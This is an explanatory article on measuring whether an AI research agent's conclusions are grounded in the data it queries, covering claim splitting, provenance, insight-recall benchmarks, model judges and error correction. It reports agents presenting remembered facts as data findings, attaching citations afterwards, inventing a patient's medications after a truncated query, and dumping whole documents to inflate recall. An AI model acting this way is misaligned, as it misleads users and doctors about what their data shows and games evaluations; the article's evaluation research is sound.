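# How to measure whether an AI research agent's conclusions are grounded in the data it queries

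## What it means for a conclusion to come from the data

An AI research agent is a language model with access to tools, usually a database, a web search engine or both. Given a question or topic, it plans and runs queries or searches, reads the results and writes a report. The findings in the report are its insights. An insight might be that sales fell in one region, or an explanation of why they fell. Some insights come from the database, some from web pages, and some from model memory, meaning what the language model learned in training and can state without reading anything. The agent tends to present them all in the same prose, and a user who supplied a database will naturally assume that the insights came from it. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, writes about agents that pick drug targets from biological data, and points out that a reader can't tell from a single output how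 much came from the supplied data and how much from training.

A conclusion that comes from the data is often called "grounded", but the word covers several different relations between a statement and a source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) criticizes similar inconsistency in the use of "faithfulness". Some researchers use it to mean that a document supports a statement, while others mean that the document influenced the model when it produced the statement. A statement can meet either condition without meeting the other.

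### How an agent works on a database

A database holds tables, and its schema lists those tables with their columns and data types. The agent reads the schema first because it needs the column names to write a query. It then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Software outside the model runs the query and adds the resulting table to the text that the model reads on its next turn. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each round as a triple (*r*, *t*, *o*) of the model's reasoning, its tool call, and the observation that comes back. The rounds repeat until the model judges that it has enough information, and then it writes the report from the accumulated history.

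*DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its database agent at most 15 turns and only five actions: list the tables, fetch the details of some of them, run a SQL query, run Python code on a query's result, and stop. A separate planning model chooses the questions and can direct each one to the database or the internet. The process also starts with a round of web research before any database queries, so the reports mix database and web sources by design.

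Much of a data agent's work is recovering from mistakes. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI's employees use on company data. If a query returns zero rows because of a bad filter, the agent looks for the error and tries again. Mistakes that return a plausible number are harder to notice. For example, joining two tables the wrong way can count the same record several times, and the result may still look normal.

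The log of all this (the reasoning, the tool calls and the returned results) is the agent's trace.

### Six violent events

Suppose a database holds a single table, `events`, with six invented rows:

| event | region | month | deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | North | March | 4 |
| e2 | North | March | 6 |
| e3 | North | April | 12 |
| e4 | North | April | 8 |
| e5 | South | March | 5 |
| e6 | South | April | 5 |

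An agent reads the schema and runs this query:

```
SELECT region, month, SUM(deaths)
FROM events
GROUP BY region, month;
```

The result has four rows, which give 10 in March and 20 in April for the North, and 5 in each month for the South. The agent then reports, "Deaths in the North doubled between March and April because of a spring offensive, while deaths in the South fell."

That sentence is partly right, so a single verdict on it would not be much use. Evaluators therefore split reports into atomic claims, self-contained statements that someone can check one at a time. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) defines an atomic claim as one evaluable factual proposition, and allows a compound sentence to be split only where the pieces keep their meaning and context. The second condition is easy to break. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring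 Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is no good either, since it leaves out when. With the missing context restored, the agent's sentence yields three claims:

- Deaths in the North doubled from March to April.
- A spring offensive caused the rise in deaths in the North.
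- Deaths in the South fell from March to April.

Doing this by hand is slow for long reports, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or labels another model's output. The DataSTORM evaluation, for example, uses one prompt to split a report into atomic claims and another to assign each claim to the database or the internet. What a judge can establish depends on the material it is given and the question it is asked.

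### Four questions about a claim

Whether it is true that deaths in the North doubled depends on how many people died there. The table is evidence of this, but it may be wrong.

**Does the data support the claim?** A source supports a claim if a reader could verify the claim from that source alone. Rashkin and colleagues suggest putting "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, then asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. The events table supports the claim that deaths in the North doubled. A reader has to add the numbers (4 + 6 = 10 and 12 + 8 = 20), but arithmetic is allowed. The table contradicts the claim that deaths in the South fell. A reader could neither confirm nor refute the claim about the offensive, because the table has no column for causes or military operations.

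This test requires judgement in borderline cases. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the claim follows only for a reader who already knows that those three films are the trilogy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, therefore want evaluators to decide in advance how much warrant counts as support. They also stress that support depends only on the content of the source and the content of the claim. For example, the events table supports the doubling claim whether or not any agent opened it.

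**Did the claim causally depend on the data?** A claim depends on a source if changing or removing the source would change the claim. Testing this requires an experiment, because comparing the report with the table can't settle it. If we change e3 from 12 deaths to 2, the North's April total becomes 10, the same as in March. When we run the agent again, it should report no change if it took its claim from the query result. If it still reports a doubling, the claim probably came from somewhere else, most likely the model's memory.

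Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. It may have used the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then found a document that agreed, which is called post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes this as writing the answer first and attaching a citation afterwards. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases.

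The trace can show that a result table was among the model's inputs when it wrote a claim, but not whether the claim depended on that table. A step may take in ten results and depend on only one. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Wang and colleagues class it as self-report. It is more text from the same model, and the computation that produced the claim may have differed from what the text describes.

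**Can a reader trace it?** To trace a statement, a reader needs its provenance, the record of which query, result table and rows produced it. For the doubling claim, provenance links the sentence to two cells of the query result (10 and 20), those cells to the query, and the query to rows e1 to e4. A trace may contain all of this somewhere in a long log, but provenance links each statement to the specific part of the log behind it.

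The agent in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) must cite, for every claim in a report, either a completed read of the database or a snapshot of the schema from the same run. Xu and colleagues say that OpenAI's agent links to the underlying results whenever it runs queries. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that "Q3 revenue grew 12.3%" deserves trust only if the number was computed from the transaction tables and the reader can inspect that computation. They add that code can compute "deaths doubled", but "the conflict entered a new phase" is an interpretation, so its reasoning must also be spelled out.

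A claim can have a working link to a result without being true, or even supported by that result. For example, "Deaths in the South fell" could link to a result table in which the South has 5 deaths in each month. VeriGraph's software checks that a claim is linked to a computed value that exists. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description of that value would still pass this check, although the link would show an auditor exactly where to look.

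### How the answers come apart

An agent can arrive at the same sentence in quite different ways. The table below lists some possible ways for the three claims, assuming the six death counts are correct unless otherwise noted.

| Claim and history | True? | Supported by the table? | Depended on the table? | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North doubled; agent computed it and linked the query | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
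| North doubled; agent recalled a news story and cited the table afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | Only in appearance |
| An offensive caused the rise; agent recalled a real offensive that did | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| North doubled; agent computed it from a wrong death count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South fell; agent misread the linked query result | No | No | Yes | Yes, and tracing exposes the error |

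The remembered offensive is the case a reader is most likely to miss, because a knowledgeable reader will recognise it as true. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu and colleagues call such insights factual but unfaithful, meaning that they are correct but the agent could not have derived them from anything it was given to read. They describe a similar pattern in which agents working through tables of company accounts explained a change in the figures by an acquisition that the data didn't mention.

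That row includes "perhaps" because an agent might not have mentioned an offensive if it had not seen April's 20 deaths. In that case, the claim causally depended on the table, since lowering e3 would remove the offensive from the report, but the table still gives no reason to believe the claim. Wang and colleagues consider it common for a result to change what an agent concludes without justifying the conclusion.

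Death counts can easily be wrong, because they often start as vague news reports. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a non-profit organisation that records political violence around the world, has to turn such reports into numbers. Under the rules in its guide, *Fatalities* (2023), "dozens" of deaths becomes 12, "tens" becomes 10, and an unknown number becomes 3 or 10 depending on the circumstances. Suppose e3's 12 began as "dozens" and 30 people had in fact died. The North's April total should then be 38, which means deaths nearly quadrupled. The agent's claim that they doubled would be false, even though it read the right rows, added them correctly and reported the sum. ACLED also divides a toll reported for several days equally among those days, so 12 deaths over three days of fighting become 4 per day. If an agent concluded that the violence was "steady" over those three days,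 the rows would support it, but only because the coding rule had created that pattern.

Company data has the same problem. Xu and colleagues show an employee asking why usage of OpenAI's connectors had dipped in December. The agent answered that a logging fault, which began in mid-November, had caused an undercount. The conclusion that connector usage fell would have been well supported by the usage table but misleading. They present the exchange as an example of what the agent gains from access to internal company documents. Using information from outside the queried data is therefore not always a defect, since here it corrected a false impression that the table gave.

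### Why it matters to the person who owns the data

Someone who pays for an analysis of their own records mainly wants to learn what those records contain. A remark about a spring offensive may be correct and even useful, and Cuccarese grants that training knowledge can improve a recommendation. But the client could have gotten the remark from a chatbot without handing over a database. A report made largely of such remarks may read well and score well on insight recall (the share of a list of expected findings that the report contains), even though it uses very little of the client's data.

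Sometimes the mixture is dangerous. Liu and colleagues found agents querying hospital records with a row limit that cut a patient's medication list short. The agents filled in further drugs based on the diagnosis and usual treatment combinations. Those guesses would be sensible for patients in general, but a doctor reading the summary needs to know what this patient took.

The origin of a claim also determines how to fix it if it is wrong. If e3 has the wrong death count, the owner has to correct the database, or every later analysis will repeat the error. If the agent misread a correct result, only the report needs fixing. If the claim about the offensive came from the model's memory, rechecking the six rows will not help, because the evidence for or against it is outside the table.

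## How insight recall is scored and what it leaves out

To measure insight recall, an evaluator needs a list of reference insights, the findings that a good report on a given database should contain. A model judge then compares the agent's report with the list. Because the judge uses only those two texts, the method is inexpensive to run on hundreds of reports, but it doesn't check the report against the database.

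### The calculation

For each reference insight, the evaluator takes the best match among the agent's insights, then averages those best scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{a \in A} M(g,a)$$

*G* is the set of reference insights, *A* is the set of the agent's insights, and *M*(*g*, *a*) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well *a* matches *g*. Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, use this calculation for agents that analyse business data. (Their printed formula has "argmax", which would return the matching insight instead of its score, but the best score is clearly what they average.)

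Take the six-row events table again, and suppose the list has three reference insights. The agent makes the same three claims as before. A judge might score the pairs like this (the scores are invented):

| Reference insight | North doubled | Offensive caused the rise | South fell | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the North doubled from March to April | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Deaths in the South did not change | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
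| In April the North had four times as many deaths as the South | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Recall is (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. A judge that could answer only yes or no would presumably accept only the first match, giving a recall of one third.

The false claim about the South still scores 0.2 because it is on the right topic. The claim that deaths in the North doubled counts twice because it is the best match for two references. Sahu and colleagues tried asking the judge to pair up the whole list at once, which was faster, but it often paired a reference with one insight when a better match was available, so they kept the slower method of scoring every pair.

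Adding a claim to the report can never lower this score, because the claim either becomes the new best match for some reference or changes nothing.

### Where the reference insights come from

Sahu and colleagues planted many of the reference insights in InsightBench. They took table structures from ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage their operations, and filled each table with 500 synthetic rows. To make repairs get slower over time, for example, they set each incident's resolution time to 1 + slope × (the date it was opened − the start date). Annotators then wrote an analysis of each dataset, with a goal, a series of questions, code to answer them and the resulting insights. The benchmark has 100 datasets and 475 reference insights. Some of these insights are forecasts or recommended actions, which can't be checked against a table the way a total can.

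*DRBench* (2025) uses invented facts about fictional companies, such as that 85% of transactions at the supermarket chain Lee's Market are linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. A language model drafts the facts, people review them, and the model then hides them in spreadsheets, PDFs, emails and chats full of irrelevant material. The files also contain distractors, which are facts about the company that don't help answer the question. Other reference insights come from a public web page, so a complete answer needs both the company's files and the web.

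DDR-Bench, the benchmark in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, relies on facts that people had already written down. Liu and colleagues picked three databases that pair tables with text or survey answers: hospital records, data from wearable sensors, and the annual reports of US companies. The agent gets only the tables and an instruction to start analysing a particular patient, participant or company, with no question to answer. GPT-5 mini turned the withheld text and survey answers into a checklist of facts, and more than fifty experts screened the items to confirm that an analyst could infer each one from the tables.

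Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) found many faults in the InsightBench list and rebuilt it in *InsightEval*. They had a model propose questions about each table, write code to answer them, and turn the output into insights. People then checked the insights.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | Source of the reference insights | Number | Scoring of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightBench | Table and goal | Planted trends and annotators' analyses | 475 | Graded |
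| InsightEval | Table and a more specific goal | Code run on the table, then human review | 1,000 | Graded, averaged over two judges |
| DRBench | Question, company files, web access | Invented facts in the files, plus facts from web pages | 1,093 | Yes or no |
| DDR-Bench | Tables and the name of a person or company | Text and surveys withheld from the agent | 2,058 | Yes or no for text; correct answers for surveys |

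For the survey items in DDR-Bench, the checker model answers the checklist questions using only the agent's insights, and the score is the share it gets right.

### Recall rewards looking in the expected place

A table supports far more true statements than anyone would put on a list, so an agent's recall depends heavily on whether it investigates the same things as the people who wrote the list. Sahu and colleagues tested this with their own agent, AgentPoirot, which writes questions about a table, answers them with Python code and asks follow-up questions. Using GPT-4o and a specific goal for each dataset, it scored 0.60. The score fell to 0.40 when they kept the same model and tables but replaced the specific goals with a general goal of finding interesting trends.

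DDR-Bench gives agents no goal, and its scores are low. The best model Liu and colleagues tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 47.73% across the three databases. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second with 38.80%, and GPT-5.2 scored 37.09%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came out in September 2025, so these figures don't show how well the best models at the end of 2026 would score.

Liu and colleagues also turned the checklist items into explicit questions for a smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B. On the company data, its answers were 70.55% accurate, compared with 45.58% for the notes it had written while exploring freely. Accuracy also rose on the hospital data, from 16.80% to 27.13%, but fell slightly on the sensor data. So the model could have found many of the missing company facts if it had been told what to look for. The researchers also examined 206 missed items from all the models by hand and attributed 58% to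 insufficient exploration, meaning the agent had skipped the relevant tables or hadn't searched deeply enough.

The score also depends on which text the evaluator reads. In the company data, Claude's notes after each step covered an average of 77.61% of the facts on each company's checklist, but its final reports covered only 60.58%, so Claude evidently left some findings out of the reports.

Low recall is therefore hard to interpret. An agent may have failed to use the database, or it may have used it well to answer questions that weren't on the list.

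### Judges that misread a match

A strict judge can reject a finding over one missing detail. Llama 3.1 405B reported that 85% of transactions at Lee's Market were linked to loyalty accounts, but left out "as of Q2 2024", and *DRBench* gave it no credit. GPT-5 included the date and got full credit. This scoring is harsh, but a percentage without its date is a weaker finding. A judge that scored on a scale could have given Llama partial credit for the number.

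Grading also depends on the judge using the scale sensibly. Sahu and colleagues chose Llama-3 as their judge partly because its weights are public and fixed, whereas OpenAI can update the models behind its service, which could change the scores. But Liu and colleagues report in *DataSTORM* that Llama-3 nearly always gave 7 out of 10, a number it had copied from the prompt, even to pairs that clearly didn't match.

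If a judge gave everything a 7, every agent would have a recall of 0.7. Sahu and colleagues published averages from 0.35 to 0.60, so their judge can't have given 7s as consistently. Perhaps the two groups ran different versions or settings of the model. Sahu and colleagues also compared Llama-3 with a GPT-based judge on a small sample and found similar scores, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that either would agree with a person.

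Liu and colleagues therefore rescored InsightBench with two other judges. They compared AgentPoirot with their own DataSTORM, running both on GPT-5:

| Judge | AgentPoirot | DataSTORM | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 61.9% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.9% | 69.3% | 19.4 |

DataSTORM's abstract calls the second gap a "relative improvement" of 19.4%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the relative improvement is about 39%. DataSTORM wins under both judges, which is good evidence for the ranking. The size of its lead is much less certain, because switching to the Qwen judge raised DataSTORM's score by 7.4 points and AgentPoirot's by only 2.8. Scores from different judges also shouldn't be ranked together. AgentPoirot scored 0.60 with GPT-4o under the original Llama judge and about 0.5 or less with the newer GPT-5 under these two judges, which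 probably doesn't mean that GPT-5 is worse at analysing data.

Comparing a judge's decisions with people's is a better check. For *DRBench*, four people decided whether each of 264 insights appeared in the reference list, and they agreed with the model judge 91.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.683. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, so 91.3% is decent but less impressive than it sounds. Rewording the insights made almost no difference to the scores.

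For DDR-Bench, Liu and colleagues ran the checker five times on about a tenth of the data. The standard deviation of the scores was always below 5% of their mean. They also compared the checker with human annotators on the hospital and company data, where it reached a macro F1 of around 90%. For the verdict "supported", F1 combines the share of items marked supported that really are with the share of supported items that the checker catches. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so the most common verdict doesn't dominate. The checker's main fault was that it was too strict. It often required specific numbers, although the agents had instructions to describe patterns and not to list figures. Occasionally its reasoning was correct but its verdict was wrong.

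These checks are reassuring about how well one text is matched with another, but they don't test whether the reference text is correct.

### Reference insights that are wrong

Zhu and colleagues examined a sample of 50 items from InsightBench. One question required a comparison across departments, but the table had no department column. One reference insight was that there was too little data on cost-reduction goals, although cost reduction was one of the categories in the table. Another dataset had two reference insights that both attributed most hardware incidents to printers, so an agent that found this would get credit twice.

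In *DataSTORM*, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 20 reference insights whose best match had scored 0.5. They attributed nine of the scores (45%) to annotation errors, such as reference insights that mentioned printers when the data had none, or called Tokyo and London high-retention cities without evidence. The other eleven were failures by the agent, and five of those involved trends over time.

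Because the sample has only twenty insights, the true share of annotation errors among half-matched insights could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. We also can't estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark from this sample, because it left out the references that agents matched well or missed completely. Still, the type of error matters for grounding. If a reference insight mentions printers and the data doesn't, an agent that guesses that office hardware problems involve printers can match it and score higher on recall than an agent that sticks to the data.

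The rebuilt list is better but still has flaws. Human reviewers scored InsightEval 93.5% for factual correctness and 92% for whether its insights made sense and met the goal.

### Long reports, precision and novelty

Since extra claims never lower recall, the easiest way to raise it is to report everything. In early experiments for *DRBench*, several agents came close to 100% recall by extracting entire documents. To prevent this, the judge now reads only the first *n* + 5 insights in a report, where *n* is the number of reference insights for the task. But if a task has ten reference insights, a real discovery listed sixteenth is not counted. *DRBench* acknowledges that the cap limits the reward for new findings.

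*DRBench* also measures distractor avoidance, which is 1 minus the share of distractors that appear in the report. This is a weak check on its own, because an empty report would avoid every distractor. The basic agent with GPT-4o scored 95.76% for distractor avoidance and 13.18% for recall.

Zhu and colleagues kept the number of insights equal, at twelve per agent, and added a score for precision. It reverses the recall calculation. For each of the agent's insights, the evaluator takes the best match among the references, and then averages:

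$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{g \in G} M(a,g)$$

In the events example, the agent's three claims have best-match scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so precision is 0.6. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.55 here. The highest F1 on InsightEval was 0.59, from AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.63.

The name is a little misleading, because this precision measures how closely the agent's claims match the list and doesn't check them against the data. In the example, the remembered offensive scores 0.6 although nothing in the table supports it. Suppose the agent had instead reported that the deadliest single event was in the North in April. That claim is true (the event is e3, with 12 deaths), but it isn't on the list and might have scored 0.2. Repeating a well-matched insight can also raise precision,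 because each copy gets full credit. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such redundancy helps explain why their agents had higher precision than recall.

Zhu and colleagues added a novelty score to give credit for good findings outside the list. An insight that scores above 5 out of 10 for precision counts as correct. Three language models examine the rest, and an insight counts as novel if at least two of them judge it correct. The novelty score is the share of all insights that are correct or novel, and the best agent reached 76.2%. But Zhu and colleagues describe giving the three models only the goal, the table's schema and earlier insights, and don't mention the rows. With that context, a model can tell whether a claim suits the columns but can't recompute a total, so a plausible but made-up finding could pass.

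For DDR-Bench, Liu and colleagues took the insights that hadn't helped with any checklist item and had GPT-5 mini compare sets of them in pairs, choosing the more useful set each time. The resulting ranking of models was close to the ranking by checklist score, which suggests that the checklist doesn't badly underrate models whose insights fall outside it. But GPT-5 mini was judging usefulness, and an insight can look useful even if it is false or was remembered rather than found in the data.

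### Why a remembered insight earns full credit

The judge's score *M*(*g*, *a*) depends only on the wording of the two insights. An agent that computed that deaths in the North had doubled and one that recalled it from a news story would both score 1.0. Their traces would differ, but the recall calculation doesn't use them.

How much this matters depends on whether a model could know or guess what is on the list. A model can't remember the share of loyalty accounts at an invented supermarket chain, so if it reports 85% with the right date, it almost certainly read the file. Agents on *DRBench* often fell back on prior knowledge or web content instead of using the company's files, which lowered their recall because the facts were invented. It had little effect on how good their reports seemed. The GPT-4o agent found 13.18% of the reference insights, but a model judge gave it a report-quality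 score of 88.23%.

Agents also can't have memorized InsightBench's synthetic tables, but they can easily guess some of the contents. One goal is to find the imbalance in how incidents are distributed across categories. Without opening the table, an agent could reply that incidents are concentrated in a few categories, and a judge that gives graded scores might well award partial credit. Zhu and colleagues tested models that received a written description of each table and ran no analysis. DeepSeek-V3's recall was 0.34 in this condition, compared with 0.50 when it worked as an agent and could run code on the table. The model could therefore get about two thirds of the agent's score without querying the data, though this wasn't all guesswork because the descriptions included some information from the data.

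Memorisation is a more direct concern with real data. The annual reports in DDR-Bench are public, so a model may have read the text behind the checklist during training. Liu and colleagues rewrote column names to make the data harder to recognise. They also audited a sample of insights for remembered facts and found that these were rare. The audit required the traces because recall scores don't show whether an insight came from the data or from memory.

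Recall can help show whether a claim came from the data if the evaluator changes the data and scores the agent again. Sahu and colleagues did this with one dataset, whose planted insight was that incidents took longer and longer to resolve. They varied the slope of the trend from −0.1 to 0.9 and counted the insight as found if its match score was above 0.5. With a slope below 0.1, no version of AgentPoirot found it. Above 0.1, the versions running on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo found it every time. Comparing scores across the altered tables showed that, for this one insight, the agent's claim followed the data.

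## Counting the share of claims that come from the database

Changing the data and rerunning the agent is slow and tests only a few insights at a time. The database-use ratio is a faster way to check where a report's content came from. It is the share of the report's atomic claims that a judge assigns to the database rather than to other sources. In *DataSTORM*, Liu and colleagues at Stanford use it to compare their agent with OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial research agent.

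### The comparison on conflict data

Both agents researched 20 topics with access to ACLED's event data and the web. The data runs from January 2020 to the start of January 2025 and has 1,630,187 rows and 31 columns. The topics came from articles that ACLED's experts published in the second half of 2024. Because the titles often revealed the conclusion, the researchers wrote a neutral prompt for each topic. For example, ACLED's experts argued in one article that President Petro's "total peace" policy in Colombia had reduced violence while armed groups grew stronger. For this topic, the researchers asked the agents only to analyze the policy's impact on violence and on armed groups.

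An agent that found the expert article could have copied it, so the search tool blocked ACLED's website and left out any page newer than the article.

OpenAI Deep Research accessed the data in one of two ways. In the files setup, it wrote Python code to analyse the raw data files, which were split by region because of their size. In the query-tool setup, it sent questions in plain English to DataSTORM's database agent, which wrote the SQL and replied in plain English.

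The systems also ran on different models. OpenAI Deep Research used a version of o3 from June 2025, since OpenAI offered developers only o3 and o4-mini versions. DataSTORM explored the data with GPT-5 and wrote its reports with GPT-5.1. DataSTORM's newer models could therefore account for part of any gap between the systems.

### How DataSTORM favours the database

After its initial web research, DataSTORM works in rounds of questions generated by its planning model. After each query, software adds summary statistics for every column of the result, such as the maximum, the median and the five most common values. These can point the planner to something its questions didn't cover, like a month with far more incidents than usual.

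Another module compares the queries. One query might search for protesters in two of ACLED's actor columns while another searches in four, so their counts would not be comparable. When the module finds a mismatch like this, it requests a corrected query.

DataSTORM keeps the best findings in a list of limited size. After some rounds, a model proposes a thesis to guide later questions and revises it as findings come in. To write the report, the system makes an outline, drafts each section, checks cited sentences against their sources, revises the ones that fail, and polishes the whole text.

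The instructions at several of these steps favor the database. The planner's prompt directs most questions to the database and reserves the internet for questions the database can't answer. The writing prompt requires evidence from the exploration and makes extra web context optional. DataSTORM's high ratio therefore partly reflects how well it followed its instructions.

| System | Database-use ratio | Match with expert article | Overall quality |
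|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, files | 23.3% | 51.2% | 46.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, query tool | 30.4% | 48.5% | 46.1 |
| DataSTORM | 66.4% | 61.8% | 52.6 |

For the match score, a model turned each expert article into a list of analytical points, and GPT-5 graded how fully a report covered each point. The quality score comes from RACE, an existing framework in which a judge compares a report with a reference, and 50 means that the two are equally good. (Journalists rated the reports too, with less clear-cut results.)

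Neither score requires the agent to have used the database. The model that writes the list is instructed to leave out specific numbers and dates. One of the points for Colombia is the effect of splits and leadership disputes inside armed groups, which an agent could cover well from news reports alone. OpenAI Deep Research also had a higher database-use ratio with the query tool than with the files, but its match with the experts was slightly lower.

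### What the labelling judge sees

After a model splits a report into atomic claims, the judge sees one claim at a time, along with the report's topic, and decides whether the claim derives from ACLED data. The labelling prompt lists what ACLED data includes, such as event counts, casualty figures, trends over time and the activity of armed groups, and what doesn't count, such as economic indicators, diplomatic actions and general political commentary.

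The judge doesn't see the agent's trace or any query results. It can tell whether a claim is the kind of thing ACLED records, but it has to guess whether the agent got the claim from ACLED.

Of the three claims about the six-row events table, the judge would probably label "Deaths in the North doubled" as database use, whether the agent had computed the figure or remembered it. It would probably give "Deaths in the South fell" the same label, although the table contradicts it. It might or might not give that label to the claim that an offensive caused the rise, which mentions military activity but offers an explanation. The ratio for this sentence would be at least two thirds, even though one of the claims counted as database use is false.

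An agent can still find ACLED's figures on other sites if ACLED's own website is blocked. ACLED names Reuters, the BBC and Al Jazeera among the organisations that trust its data. If an agent reads a death toll in a news story that took it from ACLED, the judge will probably count the claim as database use, even if the agent never ran a query. The judge will probably also count figures the model remembers from training, and the training data for models released in 2025 probably included a good deal about the conflicts of the previous five years.

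The judge could also fail to count a claim that does come from the database. For example, an agent might compare hundreds of events and conclude that a ceasefire had moved the fighting from the countryside to the cities. If the report states this without numbers, the judge could mistake it for political commentary.

Liu and colleagues checked 50 of DataSTORM's numbers by hand against the queries behind them. They sampled only claims that already cited a query, so the check can't measure how often the judge mislabels claims from the web.

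### Correcting the ratio for labelling errors

If we knew how often the judge made each kind of mistake, we could estimate the true share. Let *θ* be the true share of claims that come from the database, and *p* the share that the judge labels that way. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge correctly labels a database claim, and *q*₀ the probability that it correctly labels any other claim. Then

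$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the database claims that the judge catches, and the second is the other claims that it mislabels. Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is when the test for it is imperfect. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges.

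Liu and colleagues report no error rates for their labelling judge, so the rates here are invented. Suppose it catches 90% of database claims and mislabels either 20% or 10% of the others:

| System | Judge's ratio | Corrected, 20% mislabelled | Corrected, 10% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, files | 23.3% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, query tool | 30.4% | 14.9% | 25.5% |
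| DataSTORM | 66.4% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

If the judge mislabels 20% of the claims that don't come from the database, only 47 of every 1,000 claims in the files result would actually come from it. The judge would catch 42 of those and wrongly add 191 of the other 953, for a total of 233. DataSTORM's result would barely change because the errors happen to cancel out. The judge would miss 66 of its 663 database claims and wrongly add 67 of the other 337.

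Lee and colleagues show that, in general, an imperfect judge overstates low shares and understates high ones. The crossover point depends on the judge's two error rates. Here it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, almost exactly DataSTORM's score.

The files result also limits how often the judge could have mislabelled non-database claims as coming from the database. If it did so 25% of the time, even a report that made no use of the database should score about 25%, more than the 23.3% observed. So the error rate on those reports was probably no higher than about 23%, assuming the judge does better than chance.

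The corrected figures assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every system's reports, which can be false. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions and corrected both scores with the same error rates. The corrected scores showed, with high confidence, that the less accurate model was the better one. He recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using one set for both.

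The rates could easily differ here, because a report that relies on news coverage may contain many casualty figures from the web, the sort of claim the judge would mislabel. But only an extreme difference would erase DataSTORM's lead. For its true share to be as low as 30.4%, the judge would have to mislabel more than half of DataSTORM's non-database claims, even if it labeled every database claim correctly. DataSTORM's reports therefore probably contain a larger share of database claims, but it's hard to say how much larger. The gap with the files setup is 43 percentage points before correction, and 62 or 54 points under the two sets of invented rates.

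To measure the real error rates, people would have to use the traces to find out where a sample of claims came from. If they saw only the claims, they would be guessing, as the judge does. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If people checked 100 database claims and 100 others and found the 90% and 20% rates above, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 14% for the files setup and about 60% to 74% for DataSTORM. Those intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only 20 reports per system.

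### How splitting changes the denominator

The ratio also depends on how many claims the splitter extracts from each sentence. Suppose an agent writes in a report on the events table: "Deaths in the North rose from 10 in March to 20 in April, while deaths in the South stayed at 5. A spring offensive began in late March, after peace talks collapsed." The agent took the first sentence from the table and the second from the web.

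One splitter might turn the first sentence into two claims, that deaths rose in the North and that they stayed level in the South. Another might produce four, one for each region and month. If both get two claims from the second sentence, the ratio is 2/4 (50%) with the coarser splitter and 4/6 (67%) with the finer one. Liu and colleagues don't specify in their splitting prompt how finely to divide a sentence. They also ask for the "insights" in the article, so a model might skip background material, much of which comes from the web.

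Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the method of splitting text into claims affects a similar score, the share of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports. They tested every method on the same biographies, written by 12 language models about 500 people. Depending on the method, the average biography yielded between 20.2 and 43.5 claims, and the supported share ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

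Most of that range comes from one poor method, which turned a grammatical analysis of each sentence into claims. Only 86% of its claims matched the original sentence, and it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". With the other methods, the supported share stayed between 33.0% and 35.3%. The coarsest and finest splitters both gave 33.0%, even though the finest produced more than twice as many claims.

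Finer splitting did little harm there, presumably because it multiplied supported and unsupported claims about equally. An equal increase is less likely with the database-use ratio, because database findings tend to be dense with dates, places and numbers that a splitter can separate, while a sentence of background may contain only one claim.

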